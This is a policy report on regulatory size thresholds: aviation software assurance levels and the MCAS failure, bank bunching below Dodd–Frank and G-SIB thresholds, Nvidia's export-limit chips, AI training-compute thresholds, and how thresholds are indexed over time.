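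European regulators have considered where an aircraft flies as well as its size. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, they plan to apply the one-in-a-billion limit to electric vertical take-off aircraft that carry passengers over congested areas, even though these aircraft are small.

### Design assurance levels A to E

Probability limits suit parts that wear out or break at random. Software does not fail in these ways, but a mistake in it will cause a failure every time the conditions that trigger it occur. Regulators therefore look at how carefully the developer wrote and checked the software.

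The usual standard is DO-178C, which industry committees published in 2011. Regulators accept it but do not insist on it. A developer that uses it should meet every objective for its software's level, according to EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, guidance from the European regulator. Rapita Systems, which sells software-testing tools, counts the objectives as follows:

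| Level | Worst failure the software could contribute to | Objectives | Objectives that need independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 |

Some other counts of the last column are slightly lower. Independence means that someone other than the person who produced the work checks it, as Ansys' *What is DO-178C* explains. The checker can be a colleague in the same company. A programmer who has misunderstood a requirement is likely to write a test with the same misunderstanding, and a second person has a better chance of noticing the mistake.

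At level A, 43 of the 71 objectives concern verification, according to Rapita Systems' *Efficient verification through the DO-178C life cycle*. Developers must show, for example, that every requirement leads to code and that tests cover it. At level D, they mainly test the finished software against its overall requirements and need not review the code.

Levels A and B differ by only two objectives, but one of those objectives can require much more testing. Suppose a warning should sound only when the landing gear is up, the aircraft is low and engine power is low. Level B requires at least two tests, one where the warning sounds and one where it does not. Level A requires evidence that each of the three conditions can change the result on its own, which takes at least four tests. Flight software contains thousands of such decisions, some with many more conditions.

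### From a hazard to the required evidence

Suppose a company is developing an electronic display that shows pilots whether the wings are level. The engineers first list the ways it could fail. If the screen goes blank, the pilot knows at once and can use a backup. If it shows a false reading in cloud, where there is no visible horizon to check it against, the pilot may steer the aircraft into the ground. The engineers classify an undetected false reading as catastrophic, and this worst case determines the level of proof required.

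They then add a monitor that compares the display with a second sensor and warns the pilot if the two disagree. If the display gives a false reading once per 10,000 hours, the monitor fails equally often, and both work at take-off, the chance that both fail during a one-hour flight is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴, or one in 100 million.

| | Class I aeroplane | Class IV aeroplane |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for a catastrophic failure | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion |
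| Is 1 in 100 million low enough? | Yes | No |
| Software level of the main system | C (62 objectives) | A (71 objectives) |
| Software level of a backup system | C (62 objectives) | B (69 objectives) |

The result also depends on maintenance. If mechanics check the monitor only every 100 hours, a failure could go unnoticed for up to that long. On average, there is a 0.5% chance that the monitor is not working, which raises the combined probability to one in 2 million per hour. That is still within the Class I limit, but only narrowly.

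The calculation also depends on the display and the monitor failing independently. A shared power supply or the same programming mistake in both could disable them together, so the company must look for such common causes. It submits this analysis with its hazard assessment, failure-rate data, software records and test results.

### Does a careful process make software reliable?

Rapita Systems' table of levels also lists a failure rate beside each one, with one per billion hours beside level A. The rate is the limit for the failure condition as a whole, and meeting the level's objectives does not demonstrate any particular failure rate for the software.

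Nobody could demonstrate such a rate by testing before the aircraft enters service, because a single computer would take about 114,000 years to run for a billion hours. NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in 1993 that the testing time made it infeasible to measure the reliability of life-critical software to this standard. The objectives of DO-178C set requirements for writing and checking software, and critics object that nobody has established how much each objective reduces the chance of an accident.

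The strongest evidence in the standard's favour is the safety record of airliners, which have relied heavily on software since the 1980s. But airliners also have backup systems, trained crews and regular maintenance, so their record does not show how much the software process contributes. According to *DO178C ED12C Changes and Improvements* (2012), the people who updated the standard thought the previous version had the right balance between effort and confidence, and revised it "without raising the bar".

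There is little public evidence on how much the higher levels cost. The FAA's argument for the four classes of small aeroplane implies that the cost is high enough to keep equipment off the market, but the agency gives no figure. The number of objectives is a poor guide to cost, because a single objective can require anything from one document to months of tests.

Software can also pass a check against its requirements when the requirements themselves are dangerous, a limitation that matters for the 737 MAX. A separate standard, ARP4754A, covers how requirements are chosen for the aircraft and its systems. Boeing followed it for the MAX, but the joint review found that the company could have done so more thoroughly.

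### How Boeing classified MCAS

The MAX's new engines changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To meet the handling rules, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings repeatedly set off MCAS on two aircraft soon after take-off. The crews lost control and 346 people died (Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019)).

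Boeing rated a false activation of MCAS as hazardous, one class below catastrophic. In normal flight it rated the failure only as major, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board. The hazardous rating allowed a probability of one in 10 million per hour. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing also factored in a 1-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its flight range, so the system itself had to meet a limit of only one in 10,000. The reviewers objected that the 1-in-1,000 figure came from guidance on choosing flight tests and was not meant for this calculation.

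Boeing had not rated a false activation of MCAS as catastrophic, so the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe did not apply to it. MCAS could therefore depend on one sensor, although the aircraft had two.

### Four seconds to respond

For the ratings, Boeing assumed pilots would correct a false activation within about four seconds, one to recognise the problem and three to react. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS would move the stabiliser just over one degree in that time, which Boeing thought a crew could easily handle. Boeing also concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one, because pilots would correct each in turn.

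The reviewers found no studies to support the four-second figure. The three-second reaction time came from decades earlier, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. It applied to test pilots, who know which fault is coming. In FAA studies, some private pilots took minutes to recognise and respond to a malfunction, and NASA found that airline pilots also took substantially longer than the time given in the guidance.

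A false sensor reading also set off other alarms, which could distract the crew from the moving stabiliser. Boeing had analysed a combined failure in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave false readings. Since it already rated that combination as catastrophic, it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS, and so missed what false readings from a single sensor could do.

Boeing also changed the design after flight tests, extending MCAS from tight turns at high speed to flight at low speeds. The company considered high speed the critical case and did not update its safety assessment for the later versions of the software, including the one that went into service.

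### Who checked Boeing's work

The FAA lets manufacturers' employees approve some work on its behalf. At Boeing, about 1,500 people worked in the organisation that did this, while the FAA office that supervised them had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers. The FAA at first kept the review of MCAS safety documents for itself, then delegated it to Boeing.

Some FAA staff knew about MCAS, but Boeing's description of it was scattered across many documents, and few people saw all of it. The reviewers also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. They thought closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. They wanted more experienced FAA engineers and earlier FAA involvement in safety-critical work, but did not call for an end to delegation, which most aviation authorities use.

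They also warned that a complex aircraft can comply with every rule and still be unsafe, because no set of rules can anticipate every interaction between its systems.

### Changes after the crashes

FAA (2022) reviews the MAX and lists safety issues that include MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and how far it could move the stabiliser. Before the aircraft returned to service, Boeing changed the software to compare both sensors, activate only once per event and leave the pilots enough control to overcome it.

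The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA and allows fines for pressuring employees who act for the agency. The FAA must also check assumptions about how pilots will respond before it delegates decisions on critical design features. The FAA's 2024 guidance implements another part of the act, which calls for clear records of failures and of the time pilots need to respond to them.

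In August 2024 the FAA also standardised its safety assessment rules for transport aeroplanes in *System Safety Assessments* (2024). The change made "hazardous" a separate class of failure in the US rule, as it is in Europe. An advisory committee had recommended an update in 2001, and in 2019 the joint review criticised the FAA for letting manufacturers keep using what it called "geriatric guidance".

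## Do regulated parties stay just below the line?

Many do. After 2010, an unusual number of American banks kept their assets just under $10 billion, where new duties began. Some of the world's largest banks cut their derivatives each December, just before the date supervisors use to score them. Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to fit US export limits. Economists call an unusual concentration just below a threshold **bunching**, and use it to estimate how much a rule costs those who avoid it. For AI training runs, public estimates of compute are too rough to show whether developers do the same.

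### How to measure bunching

Economists first developed the bunching method to study taxes (Kleven 2016, *Bunching*). It applies both to "kinks", where the burden on each additional unit changes, and to "notches", where crossing a line abruptly changes the total burden. Tier boundaries are usually notches. For example, a bank that crosses the $10 billion line takes on new duties for its whole business, not just for the assets above the line.

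Suppose a regulator imposes extra duties on banks with assets of $10 billion or more. An economist fits a smooth curve to the number of banks well away from the threshold, and uses it to estimate how many there would be near the threshold without the rule:

| Assets | Expected banks | Actual banks |
|---|---|---|
| $8–9 billion | 24 | 24 |
| $9–10 billion | 20 | 28 |
| $10–11 billion | 16 | 8 |
| $11–12 billion | 13 | 13 |

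Eight more banks than expected are just below the $10 billion threshold. Just above it, the curve predicts 16 banks for each $1 billion of assets, so the eight extra banks would fill a range of 8 ÷ 16, or $0.5 billion. The economist infers that banks that would otherwise have had between $10 billion and $10.5 billion in assets stayed below the threshold, while larger ones accepted the duties. For a bank that would have had exactly $10.5 billion, the duties cost about as much as shrinking by $0.5 billion.

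Putting a dollar figure on that requires a model of bank profits. Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2022), in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, treat the duties as a tax on profits. The tax rate is 1 − (1 + ln *r*) ÷ *r*, where *r* is the size this borderline bank would have chosen without the rule, divided by the threshold. In the example *r* is 1.05, so the tax is about 0.12% of profits, or about $190,000 a year if the bank earns 1.6% of its assets, the average in their data. The figure is small because a bank at its preferred size makes almost no extra profit on its last few loans, so it loses little by shrinking slightly.

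If researchers draw the curve too low just below the threshold, they will count banks that would have been that size anyway as bunching. To check for this, they repeat the calculation for years and sizes where no rule applied.

### US banks at $10 billion and $50 billion

The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 set several size thresholds. A bank with more than $10 billion in assets had to run yearly stress tests, accept a cap on debit card fees, report to a new consumer protection agency and set up a risk committee. Above $50 billion, it also faced tighter capital and liquidity rules and had to submit a yearly plan for how it would be wound up if it failed.

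Before the Act, there were 109 banks with $10–11 billion of assets for every 100 with $9–10 billion. Afterwards there were only 42. Alvero and colleagues found no such gap at $20 billion or $40 billion, so bankers' liking for round numbers does not explain it. They estimated the following costs from data for 2010 to 2018:

| Threshold | Added cost, as a share of yearly profits | Size of the borderline bank without the rule |
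|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.41% | About $11 billion |
| $50 billion | 0.11% | About $52 billion |

For a bank with $50 billion, the two costs together come to $4.16 million a year, roughly the pay of 52 compliance officers.

Surveys of banks gave much higher figures, including 1.8% and 9.9% of profits. Alvero and colleagues suspect that banks exaggerate to win looser rules. But part of the gap may arise because bunching measures only the costs that begin at the threshold, while banks answering a survey may include the costs of rules that apply at every size. Bunching can also understate the cost if banks struggle to control their size. The researchers checked for slow adjustment by dropping the first years after the Act, and got similar results.

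In 2018 Congress relaxed many of the duties. The estimated regulatory cost at the $10 billion threshold then fell by about half, and the cost at the $50 billion threshold almost disappeared. These declines are good evidence that the duties had caused the bunching, although only about a year of data followed the change. Some bunching remained at $10 billion, where the cap on debit card fees still applied.

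At least part of the banks' restraint was real. Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018) found in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds* that banks just below the thresholds grew their assets and loans more slowly than other banks and charged some borrowers higher rates. Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Fed's research blog, also mentions anecdotes about banks staying just below the higher thresholds.

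According to *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry*, banks that eventually crossed $10 billion first slowed their growth near the threshold by taking in deposits more slowly, then sped up as they crossed, mainly by buying other banks. Once a bank has to pay for stress tests and a risk committee, it has reason to spread the cost over a much larger business. A size threshold can therefore hold back lending below the line and encourage mergers at it.

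### Year-end at the largest banks

The G-SIB surcharge depends on a score that supervisors have calculated largely from year-end figures. A bank can therefore lower its score by shrinking for a few days in December and growing again in January, a practice regulators call window-dressing.

Banks can easily shrink some kinds of business for a short time. In a repo, a bank borrows cash against bonds, overnight or for a few weeks. Most repos last one business day, according to the ECB (2023), so a bank can decline to renew them on the day its size is measured.

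*Behind the scenes of the beauty contest*, an ECB working paper (Behn, Mangiante and colleagues, 2019), found that systemically important banks reduced a range of activities at year-end. The cuts were larger at banks that had more to gain or whose balance sheets were easier to adjust. But markets are also quiet over the holidays, and banks have other reasons to look small on 31 December, including national bank levies and other capital rules.

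To separate these causes, Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, used confidential data on 70 banks from 2010 to 2022. They measured how far each bank's privately traded derivatives fell at year-end compared with the quarters on either side. Since 2016, when the surcharge began to take effect, the average falls have been:

| Group | Number of banks | Year-end fall |
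|---|---|---|
| All banks | 70 | 9% |
| Those with large trading businesses | 36 | 14% |
| Of these, banks whose G-SIB surcharge is at least as high as their domestic one | 17 | 18% |
| Of these, banks usually just below a bucket threshold | 10 | 22% |

The main test compared 15 banks that were usually within 40 points below a threshold with the other 55. Before 2016, both groups cut their derivatives by about 5% at year-end. The cuts by banks near a threshold then grew to more than 20% in 2019, while the other banks' cuts hardly changed. After adjusting for size, capital, country and type of business, Naylor and colleagues estimated that being just below a threshold added 8 percentage points to the year-end cut.

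Those 15 banks had derivatives with a face value of €351 trillion, so the extra fall was about €30 trillion, or half of the total year-end drop. The extra fall was about 5% of the world market, although a shorter version of the study, *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework* (2024), gives a range of 3% to 5%. Face value is the sum on which the parties calculate their payments, and it is much larger than what they could lose. The results for repos were in the same direction but statistically weaker.

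Three industry associations, GFMA, IIF and ISDA, told the Basel Committee that there was no robust evidence of window-dressing. The study has weaknesses. The difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant in 2020 and 2021. The researchers grouped banks by scores that already reflected any year-end cuts, so a bank that cut heavily was more likely to end up in the "just below" group. But they got similar results with several other definitions of the groups, and holidays, which happen every year, don't easily explain the change in 2016.

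The cuts can change which banks face the surcharge. Naylor and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 13 EU banks had lower capital requirements between 2014 and 2020 because they reported lower year-end figures, and that three of them avoided the G-SIB list. Each bank's score is its share of a total, so when other banks cut their figures, a bank that does not cut looks more important than it is.

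### Averages and smaller steps

Regulators can discourage window-dressing by measuring banks over the whole year. In March 2024 the Basel Committee proposed using averages, and preferred daily figures to monthly or quarterly ones, according to Retail Banker International's *Big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets*. The Committee still used year-end data for its 2025 assessment.

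Some evidence suggests that averaging works. Under a separate rule on bank leverage, EU banks could report their position at quarter-end, while some other countries required daily averages. Research cited by Naylor and colleagues found that EU banks withdrew from repo markets at quarter-end significantly more than banks elsewhere.

Regulators can also make each step smaller. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), proposed in March, would use averages for several indicators and raise its own version of the surcharge in smaller steps. Each step would be 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.5, according to Jones Day's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* (2026). A bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets that just crossed a line would then need $1 billion more capital instead of $5 billion.

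American regulators have already tried smaller steps for other large banks. In 2019 they replaced the single category above $50 billion with four categories, each of which added fewer duties. *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (Siedlarek and Wang, 2026) found that bunching decreased. But the lowest new category started at $100 billion, and many banks had fewer duties overall, so the smaller steps may not explain all of the decrease.

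Smaller steps and averages make a rule harder to follow. The Congressional Research Service's *Over the Line* notes that a simple asset threshold is objective and transparent, even though it creates a cliff.

### Restraint, reporting, splitting and redesign

A count of firms just below a line does not reveal how they got there. They have four main options, which affect the danger differently:

| Response | Example | Effect on the danger |
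|---|---|---|
| Real restraint | A bank makes fewer loans | Falls with the activity |
| Changed reporting | A bank shrinks for the last days of December | Hardly changes |
| Splitting | Ten scientists each hold a toxin stock below the limit | Stays much the same if the stocks are close together |
| Redesign | A manufacturer builds a lighter drone | Depends on whether weight causes the harm |

A firm can also leave the regulated activity altogether, as some laboratories did when they gave up select agents.

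French employment law shows why it matters whether firms really stay below a threshold or only report that they do. Many duties start when a firm has 50 employees, including the requirement to set up a works council. In *Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) studied French firms from 1995 to 2007 and estimated that the rules cost as much as a 2.3% tax on labour would. They treated firms that reported just under 50 employees as having really stayed that small. In 2022 Askenazy, Breda and colleagues compared different official records and found much less bunching just below 50 in payroll data than in the figures firms reported for tax. Part of the bunching apparently arose because some firms with more than 50 employees reported 49.

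Bunching also occurs among listed American companies, which face stricter disclosure rules once outside investors' shares exceed a certain value. *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2024) uses this bunching to estimate that disclosure and governance rules cost the median company 4.1% of its market value. A company can stay below such a line without doing less business, for example by buying back shares.

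Drone makers have redesigned their products to stay just below weight thresholds. Since 2015 the FAA has required hobbyists in the United States to register drones that weigh more than 250 grams. Its advisers based that weight on an estimate of how hard a falling drone would have to hit someone to kill them. In 2019 the Chinese manufacturer DJI released the Mavic Mini, which weighed 249 grams. Japan's threshold was then 200 grams, so DJI sold a 199-gram version there with a smaller battery, which reduced the maximum flight time from 30 minutes to 18.

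Regulators largely wanted drones to stay below the weight line, because a lighter drone does less damage when it falls. Bank regulators likewise intended the empty top G-SIB bucket to discourage the largest banks from growing. But Congress set the $10 billion line to spare smaller banks the cost of compliance, and did not intend for them to refuse loans to stay below it.

Staying below a threshold serves the rule's purpose when the quantity being limited causes the harm and the reduction in that quantity lasts. Even then, it may reduce only one kind of harm. A 249-gram drone is less likely to kill someone it hits, but it can still film over a neighbour's fence.

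### Chips built for the export limits

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips that reached two limits at once. The first was a processing score of 4,800, which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. Developers need fast processing and fast data exchange to train large models because they spread the work over thousands of chips.

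Nvidia's A100 exceeded the first limit and exactly met the second. Within weeks, the company confirmed that it was selling Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing score but slower connections. It later did the same with its more powerful H100.

| Chip | Processing score | Connection speed (GB/s) | 2022 limits | 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted | Restricted |
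| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Allowed | Restricted |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Restricted | Restricted |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | Allowed | Restricted |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Not yet on sale | Allowed |

Nvidia did this openly, and the chips were legal. But the slower connections removed only part of the chips' value for training. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, with software its engineers had written to make better use of the connections.

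In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped connection speed from the test, so a processing score of 4,800 was enough to restrict a chip. It also added limits on performance per square millimetre, because a buyer could otherwise combine many small, powerful chips. In a filing that month, Nvidia listed the A800 and H800 among the products affected.

Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored 2,368, about 1% below the 2,400 at which a lower tier of restrictions began for a chip of its density. It was much slower at training than the H100 but had fast memory and connections, which are valuable for running a finished model. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 as well.

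Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around a limit and it still enabled advanced AI, she would restrict it the next day. This approach can close a gap quickly, but it makes a published threshold less useful to companies, because a product that meets it could still be restricted.

### Do AI training runs cluster below the thresholds?

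The two most important thresholds for training compute are 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer has extra duties. California's law on frontier developers uses 10²⁶ FLOP, as did the reporting requirement in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

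The largest developers have not stayed below these lines. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the training compute of published models, counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, and Epoch estimated that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 each used several times 10²⁶.

It is much harder to tell whether other developers stop just short of the line. Most leading companies no longer publish their training compute, so Epoch has to infer it from clues such as the number of chips and the length of training. Even its more confident estimates can be wrong by a factor of about three. It could therefore estimate a run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the EU threshold, at anywhere from 3 × 10²⁴ to 2.7 × 10²⁵. Estimates for a cluster of such runs would be spread across both sides of the threshold.

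The usual method also needs a stable size distribution as a baseline. Bank sizes change slowly, but the compute used for frontier models has grown several-fold each year, so a range that contained the largest models one year may be full of ordinary ones the next. Large training runs are also far fewer than banks, so two or three models could create an apparent cluster or hide a real one.

Developers occasionally disclose which side of a line a model is on. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, wrote in February 2025 that Anthropic had told him Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model. We cannot tell from this how far below the line the model was, or whether the line affected Anthropic's decision about how much compute to use.

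GPT-5 suggests that a developer may choose a smaller training run for reasons unrelated to regulation. Epoch concluded that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier. Epoch's explanation was that OpenAI had found it could improve a smaller model more cheaply with extra training after the initial stage, and probably lacked the time to do the same with a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch expected OpenAI to return to larger runs later.

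The incentive to bunch also differs between the laws. California's duties fall on any developer that has trained a model above the threshold, so a company that has already crossed it gains little by keeping its next model smaller. The EU's extra duties apply model by model. If bunching occurs, it is most likely among smaller developers approaching the EU threshold for the first time.

### Compute outside the count

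A developer can also make a model more capable without adding to its training compute, most simply by spending more compute each time someone uses it. Suppose a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP answers a hard mathematics question 100 times, and a program picks the best answer. Each question now takes about 100 times as much compute, and the system may solve problems that the model would fail if it answered only once. The model's training compute is still below the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold.

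Training after the initial stage is easier to include. California's law counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. A rule that counted only the initial stage would leave out the kind of training that OpenAI expanded for GPT-5.

Derived models leave a larger gap. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on answers from a large "teacher". If the teacher took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and the student takes 5 × 10²⁴, the student is at half the EU threshold, although it may have learned much of what the teacher can do. Counting the compute used to generate the teacher's answers would narrow the gap but still leave out the compute used to train the teacher. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 addressed this by also covering distilled models above a certain cost.

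A developer could also train several specialist models, each below the threshold, and send each question to the most suitable one. A regulator that checked each model against the threshold separately would miss what they can do together.

Developers have good commercial reasons to use all these methods even without a threshold. Smaller models are cheaper to run, and developers can reserve extra compute at the time of use for the questions that need it. A regulator who saw more distilled models just below a threshold could not assume that their developers were avoiding the rules, but the threshold would still miss some capable systems.

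Few proposals count the compute used to run a model, but the Future of Life Institute's top tier does, through a limit on operations per second. To enforce this limit, officials would have to decide when copies of a model running at once count as one system, since a developer could otherwise split them into groups that each stay below it.

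## How are fixed thresholds kept up to date?

Governments update thresholds by indexing them automatically, reviewing them on a schedule, passing a new law or changing what the threshold measures. Indexing is the quickest, and American bank regulators are extending it to many of their rules. But an index helps only if it tracks the danger the rule is meant to control. Prices and economic growth roughly do this for thresholds based on bank size. AI has no comparable index, because the training compute needed for a given ability falls every year at a rate nobody knows precisely.

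| Method | Example | Who decides | Time taken | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic indexing | US deposit insurance rules, from 2026 | A formula, once the regulator has adopted it | Two years at most between updates | The formula follows prices, not risk |
| Scheduled review | US select agent list | The health department | Almost five years for a review due every two | Officials can start on time and finish late |
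| New legislation | The $50 billion threshold for US banks | Congress | Eight years | One vote can change the policy as well as the number |
| Replacement of the variable | US export limits on computers | The Commerce Department | 15 years | The old measure stayed in force after it had stopped working |

### From $50 billion to $250 billion

In 2018 Congress raised the upper Dodd–Frank threshold, set in 2010, from $50 billion to $250 billion in assets. It let the Federal Reserve decide whether banks between $100 billion and $250 billion should also meet the stricter standards, and the Fed made that decision in 2019 through its four categories.

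Congress raised the threshold by more than inflation and growth can explain, because it had changed its mind about which banks were dangerous. The American economy grew by a little under 40% in dollar terms between 2010 and 2018, so a threshold indexed to its size would have reached about $70 billion.

### Did the higher threshold sink Silicon Valley Bank?

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022. It had bought long-term securities that lost value as interest rates rose, and 94% of its deposits were uninsured. On 8 March 2023 it announced a $1.8 billion loss. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March, according to ANI's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure*.

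Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, led a review that appeared seven weeks later. In his covering letter in Federal Reserve (2023), he called the failure "a textbook case of mismanagement" and also blamed the Fed's own supervisors for not acting forcefully enough. The *Executive Summary* adds that the Fed's response to the 2018 law, together with a shift in supervisory policy, had lowered standards, made supervision more complex and encouraged a less assertive approach.

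The review estimated that, under the earlier rules, SVB would have fallen about 9% short of the full standard for cash and easily sold assets in December 2022 and about 17% short in February 2023. The bank had also roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, but because the rules had long transition periods, its first Fed stress test was not due until 2024.

Even so, according to the review, stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure", though they would probably have made the bank more resilient (Fortune, 2023). An earlier stress test might have missed the main weakness, since the Fed's severe scenario for 2022 assumed falling interest rates.

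American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* criticized the review, blaming inflation and the Fed's own interest rate rises instead of the 2018 reform. In September 2026 Barr's successor, Michelle Bowman, released initial findings from a second review, by Starling Advisory Group. According to NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026), Starling found that supervisors knew or should have known about the weaknesses by March 2022. It attributed their delay to a culture of risk aversion and confusion about who could make decisions, and said the 2018 changes had not caused the delay.

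Starling's findings warrant some caution because the Fed has not released the full report. *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) describes the preliminary version as an assessment of three earlier government reviews. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to Starling's connections to Randal Quarles, who was the Fed's vice chair for supervision when it loosened the rules.

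The two reviews also address different questions. Starling explains why supervisors were slow, but not whether SVB would have survived with more cash. The higher threshold probably reduced the bank's margin of safety, but supervisors who knew about its problems a year before the run could have acted even under the looser rules.

### Should a threshold follow prices or the economy?

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, finished an indexing rule in November 2025. The FDIC's *Adjusting and Indexing Certain Regulatory Thresholds* first raises old thresholds to make up for past inflation, then keeps them level in real terms. The later adjustments track consumer prices every two years, or sooner if cumulative inflation passes 8%, according to RegAlert's *Adjusting and Indexing Certain Regulatory Thresholds* (2025).

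Some American bank thresholds have been indexed to inflation for years. Since 2015, the dividend a bank receives on its shares in its regional Federal Reserve Bank has depended partly on the bank's size. The size threshold began at $10 billion and has risen with prices by 31.82%, to $13.182 billion for 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Fed Bumps Bank Dividend Cutoff to $13 Billion*. The $10 billion threshold below which the Fed treats a bank as a community bank is not indexed and has not changed. Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, has questioned whether that threshold still makes sense, according to Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026).

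The limits on banks' loans to their own executives show how long a threshold can go unchanged when it is not indexed. None has changed since 1994, and some date from 1979 or 1983, according to Mondaq's *Federal Reserve Board Proposes Comprehensive Reforms To Rules On Lending To Insiders* (2026). The Fed now proposes to raise one limit from $100,000 to $400,000. The limits would then be adjusted every five years to track nominal GDP, the size of the economy in current dollars, according to National Law Review's *Fed, FDIC extend deadline for comments on extension of credit*.

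GDP rises faster than prices because it includes real growth. If prices rise by 2.5% a year and the economy by 4.5%, a $100 billion threshold reaches $164 billion after 20 years if it is indexed to prices and $241 billion if it is indexed to GDP. A price index suits a rule meant to track a bank's real size, while a GDP index suits one meant to track its size relative to the economy that would have to absorb its failure.

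The Fed also plans to use GDP to adjust its thresholds for large banks. According to Reuters' *US Fed plans to raise bank oversight thresholds, sources say* (2026), it would raise the $700 billion threshold to around $960 billion, and the $100 billion threshold for some requirements to roughly $150 billion. The second increase is larger than GDP growth since the last update, which *Bowman’s GDP-linked proposal would lift bank thresholds by 42%* puts at 41.8%. That growth alone would raise $100 billion to about $142 billion.

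Only Congress can change some of the other thresholds, including the $100 billion threshold for stress tests. According to the *Letter to Prudential Regulators on Indexing* (2026), a House committee has passed H.R. 6553, which would index the thresholds for large banks. Supporters of the Fed's plan say that growth has pushed banks into stricter categories without making them riskier. Democrats reply that Congress already weakened the rules in 2018. Lawyers expect a wave of mergers among mid-sized banks, which critics say would increase systemic risk.

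The Fed's plan was still in development on 1 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). Bowman told Congress that day that the Fed had not updated some of its thresholds in four decades.

### The fixed coefficients in the US surcharge

American G-SIBs calculate two scores and must meet the higher of the two resulting capital surcharges. The first is the Basel score, based on each bank's share of a worldwide total. The second gives weight to short-term borrowing and multiplies the bank's dollar figures by fixed coefficients, which the Fed derived from data for 2012 and 2013. A bank's second score therefore rises whenever its business grows in dollars, even if its share of the total stays the same.

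Suppose a bank scores 400 points under both methods and grows by 5% a year for ten years, the same rate as the economy and every other bank. Its Basel score stays at 400, but its American score rises to about 650, which raises its surcharge from 2% to 3.5% of risk-weighted assets.

The Federal Reserve knew about this problem when it adopted the method in 2015, and it promised to "periodically reevaluate" the method. According to *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal* (2026) by the Financial Services Forum, a trade group for the largest banks, the Fed did not do so until 2026. In March of that year, the Fed proposed a one-time cut to the coefficients, followed by yearly indexing to nominal GDP.

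PolicyRisk (2026) reports that the Fed would divide the coefficients by 1.2 because the American scores had grown 20 percentage points more than the Basel scores since the end of 2019. The example bank's score would fall from about 650 to 540, and its surcharge would fall to 3%. If the Fed had used GDP growth since 2019 instead, it would have divided the coefficients by about 1.4.

The Bank Policy Institute and Financial Services Forum (2026) argue that the current coefficients do not account for more than a decade of economic growth. Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, opposes the cut and wants these banks to hold more capital. Barr, who stayed on the Fed's board, called the changes "unnecessary and unwise" and estimated that they would save the banks around $60 billion in capital (Schroeder, 2026).

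The banks are right that the coefficients exaggerate growth, but correcting for this does not show that the original surcharges were high enough. Yearly indexing is easier to defend because scores would still rise if the largest banks outgrew the economy, whereas a score based on shares might not.

The Fed had not finished the rule by the start of December. Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026) reports that bankers expect it to come out with the final Basel rules, which are due before the end of the year, and that they no longer expect major changes.

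### Raising the export limits on computers

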